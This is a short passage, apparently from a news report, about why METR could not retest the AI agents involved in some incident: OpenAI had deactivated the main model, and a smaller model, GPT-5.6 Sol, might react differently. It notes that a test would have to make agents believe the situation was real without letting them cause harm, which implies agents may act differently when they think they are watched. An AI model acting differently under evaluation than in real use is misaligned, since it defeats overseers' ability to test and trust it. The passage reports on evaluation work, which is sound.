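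METR could not run such a test on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents, was still available, but it might not react the same way. Any such test would also have to convince the agents that the situation was real without giving them any way to cause harm.
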